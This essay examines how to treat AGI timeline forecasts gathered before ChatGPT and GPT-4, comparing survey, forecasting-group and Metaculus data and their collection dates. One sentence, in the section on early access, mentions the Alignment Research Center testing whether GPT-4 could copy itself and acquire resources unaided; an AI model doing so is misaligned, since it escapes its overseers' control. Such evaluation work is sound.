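# Discounting AGI forecasts made before ChatGPT and GPT-4

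## AGI forecasts and the AI releases of 2020 to 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. No theory tells us when it will arrive, so those who want a date to plan around have mostly asked for the opinions of published AI researchers, experienced forecasters, or anyone willing to register a prediction on a website. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that over about five years these estimates had moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Several of the estimates people still cite most were made before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and so predate much of that shift. Anyone combining opinions today has to decide how to treat them.

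### Timelines, aggregates and information sets

People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline. A full timeline gives a probability for every future year. One member of Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record on shorter-range questions, put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2025, 50% by 2037 and 90% by 2075. Samotsvety (2023) published that forecast with seven others. AGI here meant a system able to pass a hard version of the Turing test, in which the judges actively try to identify the machine. The human participants are well informed, can consult experts and try to prove that they are human.

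The forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of coming by 2037 and a 50% chance of coming later or not at all, including a 10% chance that it would not have come by 2075. Most readers see only the 50% year, which is easily misread as a prediction that AGI will come in 2037. Another member of the group never reached 90% for any year, because a catastrophe might end AI development first.

An aggregate combines many forecasts into one, usually because individual errors partly cancel. Different ways of combining them give different answers. The years by which the eight Samotsvety members gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group published the mean, 2041. The median is 2038, because two late answers (2050 and 2060) raise the mean but barely affect the median.

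Combining probabilities takes a little more care than combining years. For an earlier set of forecasts, Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 50%. Their odds are 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. A plain average would give 30%.

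Large surveys often combine whole distributions. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), usually shortened to ESPAI, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent either gave probabilities for set years or gave years for set probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, averaged the curves with equal weight, and read off the year at which the averaged curve reached 50%. In symbols, if Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, the aggregate is

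F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t),

where the weights w add up to 1. In the ESPAI every weight is 1/n. Nothing in the arithmetic requires that, and much of the argument over old forecasts is an argument about the weights.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, already gives recent predictions more weight than older ones in the community forecast it displays. On a question with n forecasters, about √n new predictions are enough to shift the forecast substantially, so 17 or 18 are enough on a question with 298 forecasters.

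A forecaster's information set is everything they knew when making the forecast. Every timeline is a probability given some information set I, P(arrival by year t | I), even if the forecaster doesn't state I. Two careful people with different information can therefore give very different dates without either having made a mistake. Averaging many forecasts tends to cancel out individual errors in judging the evidence, but it can't make up for evidence that all the forecasters lack.

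### The releases

Between 2020 and 2023 a handful of releases changed what forecasters could know about the state of AI:

- GPT-3 (OpenAI, June 2020): a language model that could attempt a new task, such as translation or simple arithmetic, after a few examples in its prompt.
- PaLM (Google, April 2022): a much larger language model that could work through multi-step word problems and explain why a joke was funny.
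- DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022): realistic and often inventive images from a written description.
- Gato (DeepMind, May 2022): a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held a conversation and stacked blocks with a robot arm.
- ChatGPT (OpenAI, 30 November 2022): a free chatbot that let anyone with a browser try a capable language model.
- GPT-4 (OpenAI, 14 March 2023): a model that scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth.

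A capability shock is a release that shows AI to be further along than many forecasters had expected. Its size depends on what the forecaster already knew as well as on the system. Developers had had access to close relatives of ChatGPT's underlying model for months before the chatbot's release on 30 November 2022, so those who had used them had less to learn from it. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster describes how using language models, including ChatGPT, persuaded him that a type of problem he had thought a serious barrier was no harder than others they were already overcoming. He attributed this change to his own earlier ignorance rather than to major new capabilities in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. He added that he should perhaps have trusted a forecasting model he had built himself, which already projected human-level language models by 2030.

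A forecast is pre-release with respect to a particular AI release if the forecaster did not yet know about that release, and post-release if they did. For example, a researcher who answered a survey in July 2022 gave a pre-release forecast with respect to ChatGPT but, if she followed the news in her field, a post-release forecast with respect to PaLM and Gato.

### Collection dates of the main forecasts

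Sorting forecasts this way requires knowing when people answered, which is often harder to find than the publication date. Four projects produced most of the numbers that people cite.

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI in the summer of 2022. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. Samotsvety polled its members in 2022 and again in January 2023. Mostly the same people took part both times, but the definition of AGI changed. In 2022 the group used a definition from the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, under which AGI meant roughly AI that transforms the world as much as cheap machine substitutes for all human labour would.

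*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) links to two long-running Metaculus questions, one about "weakly general" AI and the other about AGI under a stricter test. Leong points out that both questions are about when such a system will be publicly known, which could be later than when it first exists.

The last project is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought experts on various threats to humanity together with superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments that mostly covered short-range political and economic questions.

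| Forecast | Run by | Forecasters | Collection dates | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 authors from two machine-learning conferences | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 4 August 2022 |
| Samotsvety, first poll | Samotsvety | 11 members | by 9 September 2022 | 9 September 2022 |
| XPT | Forecasting Research Institute | 169 experts and superforecasters | June to 31 October 2022 | July 2023 |
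| Samotsvety, second poll | Samotsvety | 8 members | 21 January 2023 | 24 January 2023 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | any registered user | continuous since 2020 | continuous |
| AGI | Metaculus | any registered user | continuous since 2020 | continuous |
| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | January 2024 |

In most rows, the forecasts were published within days or a few months of being made. The XPT is the exception, which matters because so many people cite it. Its participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. ChatGPT came out thirty days later, and GPT-4 had been available for about four months when the institute published its report in July 2023. A reader that summer could easily have taken the XPT for a considered reaction to both systems, although the participants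 made their forecasts before either was released.

A similar trap surrounds the 2023 ESPAI. The preprint appeared in January 2024, but a journal published the paper in October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues cite it by the later year. Anyone who dates the survey from that citation will place its answers two years too late. (In early 2026, when they wrote, it was still the most recent large survey of experts, which is one reason old forecasts stay in use: often nobody has collected a newer one from the same kind of people.)

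Samotsvety's second poll came 52 days after the release of ChatGPT and 52 days before the release of GPT-4. It is a post-release forecast for one and a pre-release forecast for the other, so the literature shouldn't be divided into "before" and "after" at a single date. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* does better by giving an "as of" date for each figure: 31 October 2022 for the XPT and for the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, and 21 January 2023 for Samotsvety. The Metaculus figure comes from the day the XPT closed, so those two groups could draw on the same public news. Samotsvety's members had twelve more weeks of news, including the release of ChatGPT.

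### The dispute over the 2022 superforecasters

People disagree about how much these releases should count against an old forecast, as a 2025 exchange shows. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, Benjamin Todd (2025) argued from trends in computing power and algorithms that AGI might arrive within about five years. Todd writes for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and he also posted the article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A commenter there objected that he had opened with the views of AI company chiefs, who have a financial interest in short timelines, when more disinterested groups expected a much longer wait. The commenter noted that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 50% chance by 2081. That figure comes from the XPT and uses a Metaculus definition with four conditions, one of which involves robotics.

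Todd replied that he no longer put much weight on the superforecasters' forecast, though he agreed it deserved consideration. They had made it in 2022, before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their timelines and before the later models trained to reason step by step. Their forecasts of the computing power used to train AI had also turned out very wrong, and they did not seem to know much about AI. They had earned their title by predicting near-term political events, a skill that may not carry over to a new technology decades out.

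Only the remark about 2022 concerns the date of the forecasts. If the institute had put the same question to the same superforecasters in, say, April 2023, that objection would be weaker, at least as far as ChatGPT and GPT-4 are concerned. The doubts about their knowledge of AI and about long-range forecasting would remain. Their failed compute forecasts would also still count against their judgement, although they could have corrected the numbers by then. A leading AI researcher who gave a timeline in October 2022 would still face the objection about date, but not the one about expertise.

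Complaints about who the forecasters are also predate ChatGPT. In September 2022, the compiler of Samotsvety's forecasts gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, reasoning that most researchers do not regard thinking about very powerful AI as part of their job. The compiler also gave little weight to Metaculus, whose users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions.

The complaints that a forecaster knew little about AI and that the forecast was made too early overlap, so it is easy to count one fault twice. Todd writes in his article that GPT-4 did not surprise people who had followed research on scaling, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power. If he is right, a forecast from 2022 is outdated mainly when the forecaster had not followed that research. Someone who discounts the superforecasters' answers because they knew little about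 AI, and then discounts them again by the same amount because they answered too early, has probably discounted them too much.

The argument from date also requires that the forecasters would now answer differently and that their new answers would be better. Todd's reply gives some support to the first condition, since other groups did shorten their timelines, but much less to the second. Forecasters who change their dates after a striking product launch may have learned something or may have overreacted to a vivid demonstration, and the change alone doesn't show which.

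In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a companion review from March 2025, Todd lists "before the 2023 AI boom" among the weaknesses of the XPT superforecasters. He also notes that the AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI would probably give earlier answers in 2025, so in his view even a survey taken seven months after GPT-4 was also out of date. He still puts some weight on every group.

Someone combining forecasts can treat an old one in four ways. They can exclude it. They can down-weight it, so that it counts for less than a forecast whose author knew more. They can update it by estimating what the same forecasters would answer now and using that figure instead. Or they can keep it only as a record of what people expected in 2022, which is useful for judging how accurate those expectations were, and use other sources to estimate when AGI will arrive.

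## How far AGI timeline estimates moved from 2020 to 2023

Published forecasts rarely show directly whether the people who answered in 2022 would have answered differently a year later. Most are aggregates, which can change because the same forecasters changed their minds or because different people answered.

Suppose five people give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 2035, 2045, 2050 and 2060, respectively. Their median is 2045. If two more people answer 2028 and 2030, the median of all seven is 2035. The median has moved ten years earlier even though none of the original five changed their answer, so anyone who discarded those five answers as out of date would be discarding current opinions.

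### Metaculus on weakly general AI

People often mix up the two Metaculus questions about AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver Loebner Prize (an award for chatbots), do well on the SAT's math section when given images of the exam pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system also has to be able to explain what it is doing. A typical college graduate could do all of this, but a system that did might still be unable to do most people's jobs.

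Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April 2022 that the Metaculus forecast had just dropped by six years, to 2036. A commenter on the post wrote that the forecast had hit a low of 2032 in August 2020, then risen to 2047 by October 2021. On 18 April 2022, *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the forecast as 2033 and called the fall the sharpest correction in the question's two years. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from spring 2023, gives the latest forecast and two older ones.

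| Time of reading | Date of 50% chance | Forecasters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | commenter on Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | commenter on Leong |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 354 | Leong and a commenter |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 747 | The Decoder |

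These people checked the site on different days, and their figures are largely consistent. A six-year drop to 2036 implies a starting estimate of about 2042, which is The Decoder's figure for roughly a year before its article. The commenter's 2032 for August 2020 is close to the 2033 that *Mantic Monday* gives in retrospect for the same year.

The forecast moved in both directions. It came forward by 18 years during 2020, when few people were answering and OpenAI released GPT-3, then went back by 15, then came forward by 21. The shift from 2020 to spring 2023 therefore depends heavily on the starting month. It is 24 years from early 2020 but only six from August 2020. An older forecast also isn't always further from current opinion. On this question, the crowd's August 2020 forecast was much closer to its 2023 forecast than its October 2021 forecast was.

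Nobody has a firm explanation for the climb in 2021. The commenter who supplied the history wondered whether forecasters had expected a GPT-4 that didn't appear, then treated PaLM as its equivalent. *Mantic Monday* also links the April drop to PaLM, along with DALL-E 2 and Chinchilla, a model whose paper suggested that developers had been training their systems inefficiently.

New forecasters also joined the question as the April drop happened. Another commenter on Leong's post counted about 60 who had joined within a few days, an increase of roughly a fifth. A third commenter said the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 over the preceding month. On 20 April, a commenter on the forum post *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* also warned readers to allow for an inflow of new forecasters. The square-root rule of thumb for Metaculus implies that about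 19 new predictions can substantially shift a question with 354 forecasters, so 60 newcomers alone could have caused most of the drop.

Whether that matters depends on why the new forecasters came. The commenter who counted them thought they might be responding thoughtfully to the new papers, or panicking and following the crowd on a topic where a short timeline also signalled membership of a group, and said they didn't know what to think. The commenter with the monthly figures remarked that in a real-money market it wouldn't matter whether new or existing traders moved the estimate, because a new trader's bet is as informative as an existing trader's change of position. On a site without stakes, an influx may only change the mix of opinions. Separating the effect of new arrivals from changes of mind would require each forecaster's history, so that one could recompute the median for people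 who had answered before April. Without that calculation, the drop doesn't show that an individual Metaculus forecast from 2021 was out of date by the following spring.

### Metaculus on AGI under the stricter test

The second question is much more demanding. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and sound, assemble a model car from instructions, show expertise across many subjects and do well on difficult reasoning tests. As with the easier question, a single system must do all of this and explain itself. The Decoder reported in spring 2023 that the forecast was October 2031, almost 26 years sooner than the previous year's forecast of mid-2057.

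Commenters on Leong's March 2023 post tried to work out when the change had happened. One plotted the series and fitted a straight line, which fell by 5.5 forecast years per calendar year. Using only predictions from 2022 onwards, the fall was 16 years per year. If that line had continued, the forecast date and the actual date would have met on 31 October 2023, so the line was of little use as a forecast.

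Another commenter, gwern, saw an inverted V in the plot, with a slow rise through 2021 and a sudden fall starting around December 2021. The timing puzzled him because he could recall nothing pivotal from that month, whereas a turn in February 2022 or later would have had obvious causes, including Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. The commenter dsj replied that the data were too noisy to date the turn to a month, since some predictions made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. In dsj's view, most of the fall came in one steep revision in early 2022, and the forecast had been roughly flat or drifting down slowly since. dsj suggested that a possible cause was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, which was starting to attract attention around then.

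The Decoder's figures make it doubtful that the decline began in December, or at least suggest that it was small at first. If the forecast was still 2057 in spring 2022, little of the decline can have happened by then. The figures also don't fit a series that stayed flat after early 2022, unless "early" includes April or May.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI, quotes a Metaculus median of 2039 from a literature review that Epoch AI published on 17 January 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The paper doesn't specify which Metaculus question the median came from, but it was almost certainly the stricter one, because the easier one had already reached 2033 in April 2022. If so, the forecast came forward by about 18 years between spring 2022 and mid-January 2023, and by about eight more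 in the next few months, which included the release of GPT-4. ChatGPT was public for only the last seven weeks of the first period.

Grace and colleagues also give a Metaculus median of 2031 for 2025, the same year that The Decoder had found two years earlier.

There is also some reason to doubt how carefully people answered. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post pointed to a third Metaculus question, on how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI. The community's answer was 42.6 months, but its other two forecasts placed the stricter form of AGI about eight years after the weak form, and superintelligence can hardly arrive before AGI does. Medians from separate questions needn't subtract exactly, especially when different people answer each one, but eight years is more than twice 42.6 months. Treating a Metaculus date as the settled view of a fixed group of people reads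 too much into it.

### AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The ESPAI surveys give a better view of a defined population. Besides HLMI, they ask about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report the following dates, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Milestone and probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
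|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 (259) | 2060 (461) | 2047 (1,714) |
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 (259) | 2029 (461) | 2027 (1,714) |
| Full automation of labour, 50% | 2138 (97) | 2164 (202) | 2116 (774) |
| Full automation of labour, 10% | 2036 (97) | 2050 (202) | 2037 (774) |

The answer counts are smaller than the total samples because each researcher saw only some of the questions. The 2016 counts also include answers that the team would later have removed as invalid. AI Impacts first published 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute the one-year difference to small changes in their code and data cleaning.

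Over the six years to 2022, a period that included the releases of GPT-3 and PaLM, the 50% date for HLMI came forward by one year. Over the next 14 months, it came forward by 13 years. The 10% date came forward by only two years and was still later than in the 2016 estimate. The change was mainly in the middle of the distribution. Researchers had long thought that HLMI might come soon, and by 2023 they thought it much less likely to take until the second half of the century.

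The forecasts for the two milestones are hard to reconcile. The estimate for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, but in 2023 it was still about 70 years later than the estimate for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Part of the reason may be that the automation question first asks about several specific occupations, which could make people think harder about obstacles.

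Wording affects the estimates even within the HLMI question. In 2023, the team asked some researchers for the year by which HLMI had a given probability, and they put the 50% point 17 years away. It asked others for the probability by a given year, and they put the 50% point 34 years away. That gap is larger than the whole change between 2022 and 2023. Wording can't explain the change, though, because the team used both versions in both surveys and combined the answers in the same way. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave the longer estimate, 34 years, expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 sample, which estimated 37 years.

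Most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of the researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021. The 2023 team invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at those conferences or at four other venues. Neither the preprint nor the journal paper gives a separate result for people who took part in both surveys. Even if the team had invited all 738 of the 2022 respondents again, and they had replied at the general rate of 15%, only about 110 would have answered twice, or 4% of the 2023 sample.

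Differences between the 2022 and 2023 samples explain little of the 13-year shift in HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those from the added venues, and their HLMI dates differed by about three months. Their dates for full automation of labour differed by about six years, compared with a shift of 48 years between the surveys. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a change in the regional mix could have some effect. But even if nobody in the 2022 sample and everybody in the 2023 sample had taken their first degree in Asia, that would produce a shift of only 11 years.

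The change is also unlikely to be due to chance. The team compared the average predicted wait for HLMI in the two surveys, using only respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities and trimming the most extreme answers. The average was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

These researchers also differ from the Metaculus newcomers in how they came to answer. The team emailed them, offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Just 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. A response rate of 15% leaves room for bias, but the 2022 rate was 17%, so a bias would have had to change a good deal in one year to create a 13-year shift. The likeliest explanation is that opinion in the field really did change. That is good evidence that the typical researcher of 2022 would have given an earlier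 HLMI date in late 2023, even though hardly anyone observed a particular researcher changing it. (The same researchers moved their forecasts for nearer, more specific tasks by only a year on average.)

### The researchers who answered twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that did return to some of the same people, but in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. The survey had two separate samples. The team recruited the first from recent NeurIPS and ICML authors, 289 of whom gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. For the second, they recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers.

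The new recruits gave a 50% date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 sample, which suggests that opinion had hardly changed in three years. The 2058 date differs from the 2061 in the table above because Zhang and colleagues took the median of the fitted curves' parameters instead of averaging the curves.

Among the 49 people who answered twice, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, while the estimate from comparing two samples moved by only two years. The change in this small group was not statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues treat the overall result as one of stability. Still, a steady aggregate is compatible with considerable movement among individual respondents.

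The two groups also answered different questions. The new recruits estimated when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The returning respondents answered the original question, which covered every task. The 90% threshold is easier to reach, so if researchers' views had not changed, the new recruits should have given a somewhat earlier date than the 2016 sample, but they gave a slightly later one. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own surveys because of such differences in definition.

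The 2019 result is mainly a caution about small panels when deciding how to use old forecasts. The panel's forecast moved by 14 years, slightly more than the ESPAI's did between 2022 and 2023, and in the opposite direction. Over the period of the panel's shift, new recruits to the same survey brought forward 13 of 18 more specific milestones. If a future study recontacts a few dozen forecasters from 2022 and finds a change of that size, the change could easily be noise.

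### Samotsvety, the superforecasters and the sceptics

The closest thing to a poll repeated before and after ChatGPT comes from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave earlier dates for AGI in January 2023 than in September 2022. But the group had changed its definition of AGI in between, from world-transforming AI to a hard Turing test. A system could plausibly pass such a test years before it could replace plumbers and surgeons, so the dates would have moved somewhat earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

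The group is also small enough that attendance can noticeably change the mean, and three fewer members answered the second time. If the member who answered 2060 had missed the January meeting, the published mean would have been about 2038 instead of 2041. The revision is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, but it isn't enough to determine how large any effect was.

Superforecasters appear to have moved much less. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a follow-up survey of tournament participants, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey repeated one XPT question, which asked whether world economic output would, in some year by 2100, be more than 15% above its highest previous annual level. The institute used growth on that scale as its definition of transformative AI. The superforecasters' median probability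 was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up.

The survey gives some evidence that superforecasters had not transformed their expectations by early 2023, but it can't show that they would have repeated their AGI dates. Some people filled it in before ChatGPT came out, and all of them did so before GPT-4. The respondents also overlapped only partly with those who had answered the question in the tournament, so even the quarter-point rise might reflect who replied. And economic growth is an indirect measure of an AGI timeline. A superforecaster who brought AGI forward from 2081 to 2060 would have no reason to change this answer if they thought regulation or slow adoption would keep growth below 15% anyway.

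The institute studied sceptical opinion again in April and May 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release. In what it called an adversarial collaboration, it asked 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI to look for the sources of their disagreement. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ended with a median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, ended at 20%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

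These sceptics had seen GPT-4 and heard opponents argue for concern, so their lack of movement is more striking than that of the follow-up respondents. But they were forecasting the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on much more than when AGI arrives. Someone can come to expect AGI sooner and remain just as confident that people will keep control of it. The institute also chose these people for their scepticism, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary superforecasters responded.

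### How much of the movement the releases explain

The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI came forward by about 16 years between early April 2022 and spring 2023. About nine years of that shift had happened by 18 April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT was released. Unless the forecast moved later again in between, everything after that date, including Gato, ChatGPT and GPT-4, accounts for at most about seven years of the shift.

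By a similar calculation, the estimate on the stricter question fell by about eight years in the months around GPT-4. ChatGPT's share is harder to isolate because it is part of the 18-year drop that had occurred by mid-January. In either case, no one can say how much of the change came from newcomers.

The dates are less helpful for explaining the shift among AI researchers. Nobody surveyed the same population between August 2022 and October 2023, so the 13-year shift could have followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 or both. Grace and colleagues note that the period also included two widely publicised letters about AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation in several countries. A researcher might have shortened their timeline after trying GPT-4, or after seeing respected colleagues sign a letter about extinction. The cause may not matter for deciding whether a 2022 answer is out of date,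 but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the 2023 answer is better, because a colleague's signature provides much less information about the technology than a new model does.

How much to adjust an older forecast therefore depends on who made it. For a typical AI researcher surveyed in summer 2022, a reasonable guess is that they would have given an HLMI date about a decade earlier if asked again in late 2023. There is little evidence that superforecasters in the XPT had made a comparable change by spring 2023, so applying the researchers' 13-year shift to them would assume a change that nobody observed. A Metaculus forecast from May 2022 predates ChatGPT by half a year, but its forecasters had already made a large part of the revision that people now tend to credit to ChatGPT.

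## Working out what a forecaster knew

Whether a forecast from 2022 is stale depends on what its author already knew about the systems that later surprised other people. The forecast's date is a poor guide to that, partly because people learn about new AI models at very different times. GPT-4 existed for about seven months before its release, and in that time its users grew from OpenAI's staff to include everyone trying a new version of Microsoft's search engine.

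### Dates that could mark an information set

Forecasters can't take account of events after the day they answer, but they may have stopped thinking about the question long before then. An XPT participant who settled on an AGI date in July 2022 and never returned to it before the October deadline was in effect answering in July. The publication date is an even worse guide to what a forecaster knew, since results can come out long after the forecasts were made, as the XPT's did.

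The date a model finished training shows what was technically possible, but not who knew about it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, at least two months before the XPT closed. OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI 2022). A participant who thought in October 2022 that a model like GPT-4 was years away was therefore wrong about what already existed. That mistake counts against the forecast's accuracy, but most people outside OpenAI had no way to correct it.

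Some people outside OpenAI knew about GPT-4 before its release. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting experts to look for flaws in the model, and it eventually engaged more than 50, from fields that included AI alignment, cybersecurity, and biological and nuclear risk. Anyone who both tested GPT-4 that autumn and took part in the XPT would have known things the other participants didn't. Even a tester who couldn't discuss the model could have let that knowledge affect a forecast. OpenAI also asked forecasters with strong competition records how the timing and publicity of the launch might speed up AI development elsewhere. Those forecasters must at least have known that GPT-4 was coming.

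People with early access to a model sometimes used an unfinished version. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, worked with early versions and could not fine-tune them. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

The best-documented private viewing of a model before its release is Bill Gates's. In an essay that SHRM reprinted as *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates recalls challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students, without preparing it for the specific questions. He expected this to take two or three years. In September he watched the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Gates calls it only "GPT", but the date suggests it was GPT-4.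 If he had made an AGI forecast that October, it should count as a post-release forecast even though neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 was out yet, because he had already seen what the model could do.

Before GPT-4 launched, some people used it without knowing. Just after the launch, Microsoft confirmed that the preview of its new Bing search engine had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Someone impressed by Bing in February had already seen much of the evidence, even if they had never heard the model's name.

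Even the release on 14 March 2023 was partial. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers a limited number of queries, put developers on a waiting list and held back image reading, which it showed only as a research preview. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* also dates the end of training for the image-reading version to 2022. The public therefore waited longer to try image reading, which matters for a forecast about the stricter Metaculus test.

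| Date | GPT-4 | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2022 | | ESPAI 2022 closes |
| August 2022 | Training ends and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | |
| September 2022 | Gates sees the biology demonstration | Samotsvety publishes its first poll |
| 31 October 2022 | | XPT closes |
| 21 January 2023 | | Samotsvety takes its second poll |
| Early February 2023 | Bing preview runs on GPT-4, unannounced | |
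| 14 March 2023 | Public release of the text version | |

Only for the 2022 ESPAI does the calendar more or less rule out participants from outside OpenAI who had used the finished model.

The last date is when the forecaster noticed what the models could do, which can be well after release. A commenter on Leong's March 2023 post described an argument against revising one's timeline after GPT-4, which was that everyone should have expected it already because insiders had known for years what such models could do. The commenter disagreed, because reports about AI had sounded to outsiders much like the hype for cryptocurrency scams or IBM's Watson, and outsiders could only tell whether a system worked by using it. For most people, the commenter argued, the news was only a few months old. That seems right, so saying that "people knew" in 2021 doesn't defend a forecast unless its author was one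 of them.

### Measuring how much of a release was news

A release should count against an old forecast only as far as it was news to the forecaster. The test is to ask what probability the forecast, or the model behind it, gave to a system of that kind appearing by that date. Information theory supplies a measure. If someone gave an event probability p and it happened, their surprise was

surprise = −log₂ p,

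in units called bits. An event with a 50% chance carries one bit, the same as a coin landing heads, and every further halving of the probability adds another. A forecaster who gave a system like GPT-4 an 80% chance of appearing by March 2023 gets 0.3 bits from its release and has little to learn. One who gave it 5% gets 4.3 bits, a bit more than from seeing four heads in a row. Both may have answered the same survey on the same day and put AGI in the same year. A cut-off by date treats them alike.

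A year of disappointing progress is also evidence, and it counts most against forecasters who expected a lot. If no such system had appeared by March 2023, the first forecaster's surprise would have been 2.3 bits and the second's less than 0.1.

How surprised a forecaster appears depends on how specifically the event is described. Nobody in 2021 gave much probability to a model with exactly GPT-4's exam scores arriving on the day it did, so that description would make every forecaster look surprised. "A better language model by 2023" would have surprised no one. "A public model that can pass the bar exam by spring 2023" is closer to the right level of detail, and the description has to be the same for every forecaster.

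Even GPT-4's developers could predict some aspects of the model better than others. OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that some other abilities were still hard to predict. A forecaster who had followed the research on scaling could likewise have expected roughly the right loss but had no idea that a model with that loss would do well on the bar exam.

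Being close to the developers doesn't guarantee foresight either. Gates had been visiting OpenAI since soon after its founding, yet he told a Microsoft podcast that he hadn't expected its language models, even GPT-3, to learn from text the way a person learns from a biology book. If he gave the exam result a 5% chance of coming within a few months, which would fit his estimate of two or three years, he too got 4.3 bits of information from it, but in September 2022.

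A forecaster's surprise at a release doesn't by itself determine how far their AGI date should move. They also have to judge how much more likely the release was if AGI is near than if it is far off. Someone can be astonished that a model passes the bar exam and still think that exams have little to do with AGI.

### Matthew Barnett's revision after ChatGPT

In *Updating my AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett attributed his change of mind to his own earlier ignorance. In April 2022 he publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines. By early December he had moved much closer to their view, and in the comments he explained what ChatGPT had to do with it.

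Barnett had used GPT-3 and several of its successors before ChatGPT came out, including at least one model from the GPT-3.5 series. When he tried to hold a conversation with them, their replies were often incoherent or superficial. He learned from ChatGPT that he had been bad at writing prompts and had underestimated what fine-tuning could do. He said it changed his views more than almost any other language model had. So although he had already used a GPT-3.5 model, he hadn't known what it could do.

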